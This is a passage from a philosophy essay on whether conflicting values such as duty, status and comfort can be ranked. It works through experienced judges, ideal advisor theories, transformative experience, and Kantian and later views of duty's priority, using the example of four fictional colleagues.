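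If the first Karl believes that people's time matters equally, he has overlooked a consequence of his own view, and a friend can point it out. The wife in Hill's example is a harder case. Suppose she sincerely believes that wives have a lower standing, and all her other beliefs are consistent with this. To call her mistaken, Hill needs the premise that people are moral equals whether or not they think so. Most readers will accept this premise, but she doesn't. Whether anyone should try to change her mind is a separate question.

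### Learning where a value came from

A more general rule, which might avoid this difficulty, is that a weighting is mistaken if the person would drop it on learning how it arose. The philosopher Richard Brandt defended a related test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), under which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Some philosophers extend the idea to an ideal advisor, an imagined version of the person who is fully informed and rational.

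The rule works well for sour grapes. If Helen notices that she began to despise ambition in the week of her second refusal, she may find it hard to go on despising it. But the result depends on how stubborn a person is. In *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill observed that feelings rooted in custom lie deeper than the arguments for them, and that people who hold them produce a new argument whenever an old one fails. A husband with such feelings could learn exactly where they came from and still keep them all. He would then pass the rule's test because his upbringing had been so effective.

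The rule can also wrongly classify a value as a mistake. Suppose Karl learned his sense of duty from a priest he admired, then discovers that the priest was a swindler and is so disgusted that he stops visiting his father. According to the rule, his devotion was a mistake all along, but it seems more likely that he is overreacting.

Every value has a causal history, including the ones we approve of. Most people who condemn slavery today learned to do so from parents and teachers, and many of them would have defended it if they had grown up among slaveholders. Similarly, the philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a technical distinction about truth that he had learned at Oxford, and thought he would probably have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard. This troubled him, and he saw no easy way to dismiss the worry. But if having a cause were enough to discredit a conviction, it would discredit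 all of them, including the belief that causes discredit convictions.

A better version of the rule is to check whether the process would have produced the weighting even without a good reason for it, and whether the person has any other reason to keep it. Robert Frank (2005) suggests that the desire for rank evolved in famines, when people with relatively more got fed and others often starved. If so, people would now care about rank whether or not it still did them any good. But rank once kept people alive, so Denise can sensibly ask whether it still protects her. Her father lost his job and the neighbours stopped calling, which caused her concern with status but also gave her evidence of what losing status can do.

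Even this version can't decide much by itself. On Schwartz and Bardi's account, parents and teachers would have instilled benevolence whether or not it deserved its place. So a person who wants to keep benevolence and give up sour grapes needs a reason for benevolence that doesn't depend on how they acquired it, such as what kindness does for the people who receive it. Learning a value's origin is a good prompt to look for such reasons, but it doesn't provide them.

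### Differences that remain

If the four colleagues corrected every error of the kinds described here, some of their disagreements would disappear. If Denise wanted the title only for safety, she would now turn it down, as Helen does. If Frank took the post for a thrill that he never feels at work, he would give it back. Other differences would remain. Karl would give up a free evening to spare his father an hour alone in a waiting room, while Helen, who loves her own father, would keep the evening and telephone him. They could differ in this way even if each knew everything the other knows about tiredness, clinics and fathers.

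Nobody has measured how much of the variation in values would remain after such corrections, because value surveys record people's ratings without checking the beliefs and forecasts behind them. A weighting can also look badly wrong even when none of these corrections would change it. Scanlon's man who goes hungry to build a monument to his god may have foreseen the hunger, had plenty of other options and never wavered. If his faith doesn't rest on a factual error, Hume would have no further criticism of him. Nussbaum and Hill would still criticize his choice, because they think a person's health and equal standing matter even if that person gives them no weight.

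## Can someone who knows two lives judge between them?

Even if Karl and Helen corrected all their errors, he would still give up a free evening for his father and she would still keep hers. They could ask someone who has lived both ways. Suppose Nora, a retired director of the firm, held a post like the one on offer for eight years, then left to nurse her mother for six. She tells the four colleagues that the nursing years were better. Her opinion seems to deserve more weight than Denise's, since Denise has tried neither life.

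Philosophers since Plato have appealed to judges who know both lives. Plato chose a philosopher as the judge, and John Stuart Mill chose a group of experienced people. Several more recent writers choose an imaginary, fully informed version of the person whose life is in question.

### Plato's three lovers

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates divides the soul into three parts. Appetite wants food, drink and sex, and the money that buys them. Spirit wants honour and victory, and reason wants to understand. One part rules in each person, so there are three main types of people: lovers of gain, lovers of honour and lovers of wisdom, or philosophers. Frank is somewhat like the lover of gain, and Denise is fairly clearly a lover of honour. None of the three types is devoted to duty.

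Each type praises its own life as the most pleasant. The lover of gain sees little in honour or learning unless they bring in money, the lover of honour finds money vulgar, and the philosopher regards eating and drinking as mere necessities. Franklin, in *Pleasure and Subjectivity in the Republic IX ‘Authority Argument’ (580d3-583a10)*, points out that all three rank the same activities: making money, being honoured and learning. They disagree about how pleasant these activities are, not how noble.

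Socrates says that a good judge needs experience, wisdom and skill in reasoning, and he argues that the philosopher has most of each:

1. The philosopher has enjoyed food and gain since childhood, and he receives honour when he succeeds, as the others do. Neither of the others has known the pleasure of philosophical understanding.
2. Only the philosopher has had his experiences together with wisdom.
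3. People should settle such questions by argument, which is the philosopher's own tool.

So Socrates accepts the philosopher's ranking, with wisdom first, honour second and gain last.

The claim about experience is the easiest to attack. A philosopher may win a prize, but he cares more about his next argument, whereas Denise would be happy about the prize for weeks. So he doesn't get the pleasure an honour-lover would take in it. Franklin thinks Plato's own psychology supports this objection, because the ruling part of the soul affects how a person enjoys everything. A lover of gain, for example, can enjoy an honour and still find it frivolous. Nobody can enjoy honour as Denise does without becoming like her, and a philosopher who did would no longer be a philosopher.

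Julia Annas and C. D. C. Reeve, two commentators on the *Republic*, defend Plato by saying he is comparing whole lives. People may differ harmlessly about food, but experience and clear thinking can show whether a way of life becomes dull or frustrating over forty years. This is a good reply if the life is a drug addict's. But Franklin answers that Plato is comparing people who succeed at what they pursue. An executive who loves money may enjoy earning and spending it into old age, and she would find a life of study dull and often painful. She hasn't miscalculated if she says she would enjoy the philosopher's life less.

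Franklin's own solution is to separate enjoyment from pleasantness. Enjoyment is what a person feels, which varies with character, while pleasantness is a fixed property of the activity. A trained musician may get all the pleasure a sonata offers while a beginner misses most of it, and people can enjoy something more than it merits. Franklin compares Plato's philosopher to a parent who insists that Beethoven holds greater pleasures than Taylor Swift. The parent can't deny that the teenager enjoys Taylor Swift more, but can still think the teenager's enjoyment is a poor guide to how pleasant the music is.

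To defend this view, Plato needs to explain what makes an activity pleasant, apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. In his next argument, he describes pleasure as being filled with what suits our nature, which he thinks lies chiefly in reason. He also explains how enjoyment can mislead. People who have just recovered from an illness find ordinary health delightful, but only because it contrasts with their earlier pain. A philosopher has had pleasures like this, such as drinking when very thirsty. According to Franklin, the philosopher can therefore recognise the same exaggeration in other people's delight in fame without having been famous.

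This makes Plato's position consistent, but the philosopher's authority now depends at least as much on a theory of human nature as on his experience. Denise has no reason to defer to him unless she accepts the theory. If she accepts it, she'll conclude that recognition is less pleasant than she finds it, but she will still enjoy her own life more than she would his.

Plato may not have expected the argument to persuade everyone. It is the second of three proofs in Book IX that the just person is happiest, and Socrates calls the third the greatest and most decisive. Sommerville (2019), in *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9*, argues that Plato aimed the first two proofs at the parts of the soul below reason, and that they wouldn't convince a philosopher. Sommerville treats the three proofs as independent, whereas Franklin thinks the second relies on the third. On either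 reading, the appeal to an experienced judge doesn't settle the question by itself.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill let people who had experienced two pleasures judge between them, rather than leaving the judgment to the philosopher. Jeremy Bentham had measured pleasures only by their amount, so enough of an easy pleasure could outweigh any other. Mill thought that some pleasures were also higher in quality. On his test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it". It is higher in quality if they would choose it even when it brought more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. This kind of superiority resembles what Griffin calls trumping and discontinuity. If the judges disagree, Mill accepts the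 majority's view.

A jury is less likely than a single philosopher to be swayed by one person's quirks, but Mill didn't poll anyone. He took it as an unquestionable fact that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties, and said no intelligent person would agree to become a fool. He needs judges who have lived both lives, but the intelligent people he has in mind have never lived as contented fools.

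Mill also knew that some people who love poetry in their youth later give it up for idleness and drink. He replied that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which dies easily if it isn't used. In some cases he must be right. But if choosing the lower pleasure always counts as proof that someone can no longer judge, then nothing could count as evidence against Mill's ranking. He needs some independent sign that a person has lost the capacity, such as being unable to follow a poem they once understood. Denise could similarly ask Nora, who says her years as a director were hollow, whether she ever enjoyed the title and, if so, whether she remembers what that was like.

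In a 1991 essay on Mill's idea of experiments in living, Elizabeth Anderson treats the verdicts of experienced people as evidence about what is good. Her main example is Mill's own life. His father brought him up on Bentham's principles, and at twenty he became severely depressed when he realised that achieving all his aims wouldn't make him happy. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover. According to Anderson, Mill took this as an experiment that counted against Bentham's theory, which couldn't explain either the depression or the recovery. On this reading, experienced judges can be wrong, and a better explanation of their experiences could overturn their verdicts.

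Elijah Millgram, in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2000), takes Mill to hold that people's desires settle what is desirable. If so, the judges' preference for poetry makes it the higher pleasure, rather than revealing that it already was. It is then hard to see why Mill should consult only experienced people. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Millgram among several critics who make this complaint about theories that base a person's good on informed desires. Another of these critics, David Enoch, gives the example of a watch. We change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to change the battery.

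Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. Someone who wants to find out which flavour she likes best should clean her palate between tastings and be equally hungry for each. Otherwise her preference may depend more on her toothpaste than on the ice cream. This care makes sense even if no flavour is best apart from her liking it. Sobel seems to be right about ice cream, but tasting a flavour barely changes a person, and eight years as a director may change her considerably.

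Mill's phrase about moral obligation also limits what his test can show. He wanted to know which pleasures add most to happiness, and choosing a pleasure out of duty doesn't show that. Sobel keeps the restriction when he restates the test for a single person. If someone fully knows both options and, moral considerations aside, prefers x to y for its own sake, then x does more for her well-being. This allows for self-sacrifice, because she can knowingly choose what is worse for her.

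It also means the test can't rank duty against comfort. If Nora nursed her mother because she owed it to her, Mill has to set that reason aside and ask what she would have preferred without it. If she would have preferred the director's office and a good night's sleep, we would know which life she found more agreeable, but not whether she was right to go home. The test compares enjoyments, such as Karl's enjoyment of an afternoon with his father and Helen's enjoyment of an evening's rest, so it can't weigh Karl's duty to his father.

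### An advisor with full information

A majority of experienced people could still be wrong about what is good for Denise, who may not share their tastes. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton therefore look to Denise's own desires, corrected for ignorance. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers reached Railton's version by repairing simpler ones:

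1. Something is good for Denise if she wants it. But she might want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.
2. Something is good for her if she would want it once she had the facts about it. But she might not understand the facts, or know what the alternatives would be like.
3. Something is good for her if she would want it after experiencing every life open to her, with enough intelligence to understand them all and no errors in choosing means to her ends. But this informed Denise may be very unlike the real one. If she has come to love proving difficult theorems, her wish to prove more of them is no guide for someone who never studied mathematics.
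4. Something is good for Denise if her informed self, thinking about Denise's actual situation, would want Denise to want it.

The last of these is roughly Railton's definition. He says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. Asking what the informed self would advise, rather than what it would want, also solves a simpler problem. In an example from LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author, someone who knows everything has no wish to look up when a film starts, but would advise an ignorant self to do so.

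Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this informed self an Ideal Advisor. The idea is appealing partly because it keeps a person's good connected to what moves that person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that without this connection, people could ask why they should take any interest in their own good. Plato's executive could ask the philosopher that question when he tells her that his life is more pleasant. She would find it harder to dismiss advice from someone who started with her own character.

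It is harder to ensure that the advisor means well. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself but hard work for his uninformed self. We would conclude that the advisor has a perverse wish to see the uninformed man suffer, not that hard work is good for him. Railton could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the definition was meant to explain what being good for someone is.

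Railton's definition also implies that the monument in Scanlon's example would be good for the hungry man if his informed self wanted him to keep building it.

### Living every life in turn

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that an informed person's outlook would still change over time. An informed Denise of thirty might advise her to take the post, while an informed Denise of seventy might advise against it. Choosing one as the real advisor looks arbitrary. Combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against the other, which is much like the original problem of weighing two people's values. All the informed Denises might agree, but anyone who claims they would needs to show why.

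His other objections begin with two claims about what the advisor would have to know. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them. Denise can know the hours and the pay without knowing what it is like to wake at three every night because her mother is calling. The second is that living one life can bias a person's experience of another. After eight years of giving orders, Nora probably found the sickroom more humbling than a woman who had always lived quietly would have. If she had nursed her mother first, she might have found the director's office absurd from the start. Nora has lived the two lives in only one order, so she can't separate what nursing is like from what it is like after being a director.

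The best arrangement Sobel can find is to let the advisor live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. When she has lived them all, every memory comes back at once. Because she forgets, the order of the lives doesn't affect how she experiences each one. But she has to judge them after the memories return, when she has an outlook she never had while living them. Suppose she remembers being proud of a title and also remembers nursing a dying parent. Recalling the pride alongside the memory of nursing may be quite unlike feeling it at the time, and may leave her unable to judge what the pride was worth.

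Sobel adds two less central worries. The first is that recovering so many memories might drive the advisor mad. The second is that she might become so used to her superior condition that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead, as some people might think of their own lives after a severe brain injury. Commenters on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the post by crazy88 and a co-author, dismiss both worries as treating an idealised judge too much like a human being. One commenter adds that an advisor who pitied her ordinary self should recommend improving that self's condition instead of ending her life.

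But making the judge less human also creates a problem. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Karl's afternoons with his father matter to him partly because few are left. An advisor who had lived a thousand lives, each with a different father, might know more about such afternoons than Karl does but care less about any one of them.

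### Can one person appreciate both?

In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two reasons for doubting that a bird's-eye view of our options would help us choose well. The first is that an advisor with this view, an imagined version of ourselves, may care about things we don't. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor must be able to feel for them. If the woman herself has no such feeling, her advisor's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary self's craving for chocolate would move someone who hates it.

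The second reason is more damaging because it casts doubt on whether there could be an advisor at all. Someone can try both licorice and peach ice cream without changing her tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a sensibility that the other would stifle. A sympathetic person would find the obtuse life painful because she would keep noticing what it ignores. An obtuse person would find the sympathetic person's evenings boring and her worries puzzling. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to take on whichever sensibility each life requires. In Rosati's view, such an advisor would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either life.

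Duty and status may sometimes be opposed in this way. Someone who feels a duty to a sick parent, as Karl does, will find it hard to enjoy an awards dinner while that parent waits at home. Denise would enjoy the dinner because she wasn't listening for the telephone. If Nora now feels the duty Karl feels, she can report that the dinners were hollow, but they may be hollow only to people who feel that duty.

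Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to difficult problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He adds that her argument applies to full information in the strict sense, where the advisor knows everything about the options, but not to theories on which the advisor knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This reply is fair and may save the theory as an account of Denise's good. But an advisor limited to what Denise can appreciate is no longer a neutral judge between her life and Karl's. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) answers Rosati differently, by counting people's ideals about who they want to be among the motives the advisor should consider. Denise's advisor could then consider any wish she has to be a more attentive daughter.

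### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes a similar difficulty for ordinary people making decisions. Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people what something is like in a way nothing else could. Some also change what people care about. Having a first child often does both, so prospective parents cannot imagine the result very well or assume they will judge it by their present values.

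Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love their new life and that no human could understand it. They have tried both lives and may be sincere, but becoming vampires changed their tastes, so their approval could be an effect of the change and not a reason to make it. The same doubt applies to Nora's praise of nursing if six years of it made her value being needed.

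If nine out of ten people who took such a post said in a survey that they were glad, Denise would have good evidence that she would be glad too. But Paul worries that someone who relied on this alone would be ignoring her own view of what her life should be like. Paul suggests that people can instead choose according to whether they want to discover the new life and the preferences that come with it. That could be a sensible way for Denise to decide, but it doesn't rank the two lives, because someone can be curious about a life without thinking it better.

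In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) shows that changing preferences cause problems even when a person would give the same answer from both sides. His own cases include a philosopher deciding whether to teach at Oxford or play folk fiddle in Sweden, who would come to prefer whichever life she chose. A more awkward case is someone considering marriage who would prefer being single if married and being married if single. Bykvist states the problem exactly with a grid of numbers, which the table below applies to Denise. A positive number means that she favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent.

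| | Her attitude to life as a carer | Her attitude to life as a director |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives as a carer | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives as a director | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the carer's life in both rows, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. It is natural to conclude from this that the carer's life is better for her. But it is also natural to think that a life is good for a person only if she favours it while leading it. She would favour her life as a director (6) but be indifferent to her life as a carer (0), so the director's life is good for her and the carer's life isn't. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the two ideas contradict each other.

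Bykvist gives up the first idea. He concludes that how people would feel about a life they never lead has no bearing on how good that life is for them, and that only their feelings about a life while they are leading it count. If he is right, Denise would learn more from what Nora wrote in her diary at the time, such as in her fifth year of nursing, than from what Nora says now about which life was better.

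In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a problem with judging each life from inside. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason for anyone to give it to him now. Hill's deferential wife is also happy with her life. If Bykvist's standard counts every favourable attitude, lives that people have merely adjusted to will meet it. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that the attitudes in his grid are already rational, autonomous and authentic. A defender of the standard would then need a way to tell which attitudes those are. Even then, comparing Nora's contentment at forty with her contentment at fifty raises many of the same problems as comparing two different people's.

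Bykvist thinks full information would remove the conflicts in some cases, by making a person's preferences agree. Frank wants the post for the excitement, so he may stop wanting it if he learns that it would bore him. He wants the post only if he will go on wanting it. Ideals don't have this condition, so Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then and no longer cares. Karl likewise wants his father to have company even if Karl becomes someone who wouldn't mind leaving him alone. Learning that he would be quite content as that man would probably alarm Karl more than it would persuade him.

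### Advice without a complete ranking

Sobel's argument shows at most that even a very well-informed judge cannot compare some pairs of lives. gwern, another pseudonymous writer, outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, and a commenter there gives an easy comparison between two people who each live for a day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, while angry baboons beat Bob up, and nobody needs to live both days to know that Alice's is better.

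*Against utilitarianism* also describes two replies from graduate theses. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and that we accept rough comparisons all the time. Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to adopt the outlook of a life to assess it, since knowing facts about the life could be enough. A doctor who has never had depression can know that it is bad for her patients. But Tupa's reply is less convincing about Denise's pride in her title, because the facts about her pride don't settle how much it should count.

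Another proposal is to imagine many informed versions of a person, each of whom has followed a different path, and let them bargain and vote over what the real person should do. crazy88 and a co-author take up this idea, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, while considering whether an AI could work out what people would wish for if they knew more. None of the versions needs to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. But no member of this parliament has experienced all the lives under discussion, and any of them may misjudge the ones they haven't led. The result also depends on which versions are included. If most of the possible Denises are directors, the directors will win, but their victory would be weak evidence of the merits of being a director.

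If a vote depends too much on which versions of a person take part, one could count only unanimous advice. Another commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that we can treat two lives as incomparable when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other. This gives a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of lives and leaves others unordered. For example, three informed versions of Denise might rank three options: taking the new post with weekends free, taking it but working every weekend, and refusing it to look after her mother.

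| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denise who last lived as a director** | post, weekends free | post, weekends worked | mother |
| **Denise who last lived as a carer** | mother | post, weekends free | post, weekends worked |
| **Denise who lived a mixture of both** | post, weekends free | mother | post, weekends worked |

All three rank the post with free weekends above the post without them, so the partial ranking does too. They disagree about whether caring for Denise's mother is better than either version of the post, so those pairs are left unranked. Denise can still use this partial ranking, because it means she shouldn't take the post without free weekends if she can have it with them, whatever she decides about her mother.

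A rule of unanimity gives every advisor a veto, including a confused one. If a fourth Denise liked working weekends because she had forgotten what rest was like, the advisors would lose even the one ordering they had agreed on. We could justify excluding her because she is ignorant of something relevant. It would be much harder to justify excluding the Denise who last lived as a carer, who knows as much as the others and gives different advice. Her disagreement also doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. The advisors may have a blind spot from the lives they led, and one of them may be right.

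Nora's testimony can be useful to Denise even if it doesn't settle which life is better. Nora can tell her that the title impressed the neighbours for about a month, that the firm got rid of two directors in eight years, and that nursing was lonelier than she had expected. Denise can check these reports against what other directors and carers say, and the reports may well change her mind, since she wants the post partly for safety. When Nora adds that recognition isn't worth having, Denise should ask what she noticed that led her to think so. If Nora noticed that her colleagues' praise was insincere, Denise has learned something about the praise. If Nora can say only that she stopped caring about recognition, Denise has learned that people can stop caring about it, but not whether she should.

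## Does duty outrank the other three for everyone?

Duty can apparently give a person a reason to act even if they don't care about it, unlike status or most appetites. If Karl lost interest in his father, his father would still need to get to the clinic, and most people would think Karl still ought to take him. Denise, however, would lose most of her reason to pursue a title if she lost interest in titles. Comfort is somewhere in between, because severe pain seems to give Helen a reason to see a doctor even if she is too proud to mind it.

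This makes duty hard to fit into the formula for the worth of an option, which gave each value a weight. Value surveys measure how much people care about duty, not what they owe. Denise could rate duty at 2 and Karl at 6, and each could still owe a sick parent the same care. So perhaps duty limits which options a person may choose, and only the other three values are weighed in choosing among them.

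### Kant on duty and inclination

The best-known view of this kind comes from Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He contrasts duty with inclination, meaning desires that depend on what a person happens to feel. Comfort and appetite would count as inclinations, and so does the love of honour, which Kant thinks deserves praise but not esteem when it happens to serve the common good.

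One of his examples is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because fair prices are good for trade. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it. Another is a man who loves helping people until grief takes away his sympathy. If he then makes himself help someone, feeling nothing, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant need not say that Karl would be a better man if he disliked his father, though readers sometimes conclude this. He removes the affection from the example to make the motive easier to see, and a son who would go to the clinic without affection can still feel it when he goes. But Kant does say that kindness from sympathy alone has no true moral worth, which is hard to accept about a son.

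Kant also distinguishes two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative is a command to do what will get you something you want, such as "work weekends if you want to be a director", and Denise can escape it by no longer wanting to be one. A categorical imperative applies whatever you want. Kant tests a principle by asking whether you could will that everyone act on it. Suppose Frank borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Frank couldn't get a loan by making one.

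Kant has no comparable test for ranking the inclinations. He thinks that everyone wants happiness but that nobody can form a definite idea of it. A man with gout may choose the rich dinner and accept the pain, because the dinner is certain and the happiness of good health isn't. So Kant puts duty above comfort, appetite and status but gives Helen, Frank and Denise no way to rank those three.

### Two ways to put duty first

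Kant writes that every other motive must give way to duty. This could mean that duty trumps the other values in Griffin's sense, so that the smallest amount of duty outweighs any amount of status. It could also mean that moral reasons have authority over people regardless of what they want.

A value can take priority over someone's other values without binding people regardless of what they care about, and vice versa. A stamp collector might give up any amount of comfort for one more stamp, but nobody else has to value stamps that way, and neither does he if he loses interest. If Karl promises to return a borrowed pen by Friday, he is obliged to do so even if he doesn't care about the pen, though something more important can still outweigh that obligation.

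Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity, fits duty better, because a serious enough duty, such as saving a parent's life, quite plausibly outranks any amount of status. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a second form of discontinuity, in which, once someone has enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. This form seems nearly as hard to believe as trumping, because it would mean that Denise, once she had enough recognition, could never rank more of it above a duty as slight as returning the pen.

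Another claim is that Karl always has most reason to do what is, all things considered, his duty. W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which count in favour of an act, from a person's actual duty, which depends on everything morally relevant in the situation. A promise about a pen always counts for something, but stopping to help at an accident can outweigh it. If the burden on Karl can also affect his actual duty, this claim becomes much easier to accept, but also less informative, because most of the weighing happens in deciding what his duty is.

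### When duty is bad for the person who does it

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, could not show that duty takes priority even in this sense. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he accepted that other people's happiness is as worth pursuing as one's own. But he also thought that the difference between one person and another is fundamental, so each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in a way that they aren't concerned with anyone else's. Someone could therefore accept the principle of benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness. Sidgwick took this to be common sense and held it himself.

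If refusing the post would serve the general happiness but make Karl less happy, a principle of reason supports each choice. Sidgwick thought such cases fairly rare, but in them practical reason would be "divided against itself" and the choice would have to be left to impulse. According to *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008), Sidgwick thought that only a just God could prevent the conflict. *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* quotes the end of his first edition, where he writes that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos".

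Sidgwick's conclusion seems too strong. If Karl could save his father's life by missing one night's sleep, his reason to do so would be far stronger than his reason to sleep. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that we can compare self-interested and impartial reasons, but only roughly. If Parfit is right, Karl might have sufficient reason either to take the post or to refuse it when the stakes on each side are similar, but not when one side's stakes are much higher, as in the sleep example.

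### People who don't care

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot attacks the claim that morality has special authority. She points out that rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who despises table manners still shouldn't eat soup with his fingers at a formal dinner. Foot argues that this rule is categorical in form because it doesn't depend on what the guest wants, yet he may have no reason to obey it. She concludes that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, reports that she traces morality's greater force to the way people teach it.

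Suppose Denise's rival Omar also has a sick mother and doesn't care what happens to her. Foot can call him callous and say that he ought to visit, but on her 1972 view he may have no reason to go. Karl loves his father, and that lasting concern gives him a reason to go even when he doesn't feel like driving. *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Beck, 1971) explains that Foot separates passing inclinations from a person's interests and deeper desires.

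Foot later changed her mind. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says she had taken it for granted that reasons must rest on a person's desires. That assumption is doubtful outside morality too. Even if Frank doesn't care what happens to him at seventy, he still seems to have a reason to pay into a pension. Someone who accepts this can't argue that Omar has no reason to visit his mother merely because he doesn't want to.

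Omar may still be impossible to convince. Sidgwick admitted that he didn't know how to convey the notion of moral obligation to anyone who entirely lacked it. But Omar could have a reason that no argument would get him to recognise.

### Personal projects and moral saints

Bernard Williams was more concerned about what morality might require people to give up. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he argued that people have ground projects, the commitments that give them a reason to go on living. If impartial morality required Frank to abandon his projects, he would lose what makes him care about the world at all. Williams thought it could be unreasonable to expect anyone to accept that loss.

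His best-known example is a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man first reflects that morality permits husbands to save their wives, he has had "one thought too many". Karl likewise takes his father to the clinic because he is his father. So a ground project doesn't have to be selfish, and Williams's argument doesn't generally favour careers over parents. It also protects Denise's pursuit of the title less than she might hope, because she would probably find plenty to live for without it. Even if her career were all she lived for, that would explain her leaving her mother with nobody to feed her, but would hardly justify it.

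Susan Wolf (1982) argues in *Moral Saints* that it isn't always better to be morally better. She imagines a saint whose every action is as morally good as possible. If he spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam, he has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. He also has to look for the best in people, which makes it hard for him to enjoy sarcasm. An Olympic swimmer gives up a great deal too, but she does it for something she loves more. Wolf thinks the desire to be as good as possible demotes all other desires rather than competing with them, until the saint has hardly any self left that wants particular things.

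Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints aren't like this. Many have offended people by being very truthful, St Francis was more eccentric than bland, and saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. Adams is probably right about historical saints, but few of them fit Wolf's definition. St Francis, for example, is said to have spent time preaching to birds when he could have been nursing lepers.

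Wolf allows that moral value may be the most important kind, and her argument gives Karl no reason to leave his father in the waiting room and go home to practise the oboe. It does give him a reason to keep playing on other evenings, even though he could always spend them doing more good.

### Permission to favour one's own life

Samuel Scheffler proposed a rule about how much people may favour themselves in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He starts from the view that people must always bring about the best outcome, counting everyone equally, and adds a permission to give extra weight to their own interests. Roughly, Denise may choose something less than the best if

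loss to others ≤ M × what doing the best would cost Denise,

where M is a number greater than 1. Suppose M is 3, and refusing the post would be best overall but would cost Denise 10. If accepting it would cost her mother 20, because a paid carer is worse company than a daughter, Denise may accept. If her mother would have no care at all and lose 60, she may not. Karl may refuse the post to look after his father even when the rule would let him accept, because nobody has to use the permission.

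It is hard to say what M should be, and the rule also requires us to measure Denise's losses and her mother's in the same units. Shelly Kagan objected that the rule as it stands would let people harm others for their own benefit. If Denise could gain 10 by taking savings worth 20 to her mother, the figures would be the same as in the case of the paid carer. Scheffler could add a ban on harming people, but he argues in his book that such bans are hard to justify.

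Wolf objects to the language of permission. She thinks someone like Frank, who loves his work, has a good reason to do it and doesn't need permission first. That seems right for most of his working days, but not for a day when his mother has had a fall.

### Family honour and real obligations

A person or a culture can also regard something as a duty when it isn't one, so feeling bound by a duty doesn't prove that one has it. Suppose Denise's cousin refuses to speak to his sister because she married a man the family had rejected. He misses her, but thinks the family's honour requires his silence. It feels to him like a command that holds regardless of what he wants, much as Huckleberry Finn felt he ought to hand over Jim.

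It helps to ask who could fairly complain if the supposed duty went undone. If Karl left his father stranded at the clinic, his father could. If the cousin telephoned his sister, his parents might be ashamed, but it is hard to see what right of theirs he would have violated. Much of what they call honour is status among the neighbours, though that may still matter a great deal. If the neighbours would stop trading with the family, the harm to his parents, rather than the code of honour, gives the cousin a real reason to be careful.

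People can also disagree about where a real duty comes from. In a 1979 essay, Jane English argued that grown children don't owe their parents repayment for bringing them up, because a parent's sacrifices aren't a loan. She thought their duties come from friendship with their parents. If so, Karl should help his father because they are close, while a son whose father had beaten him might owe much less. Someone who thinks of the duty as a debt may expect more from that son. On either view, Karl should still go on days when he doesn't feel like it.

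### Choices within the limits

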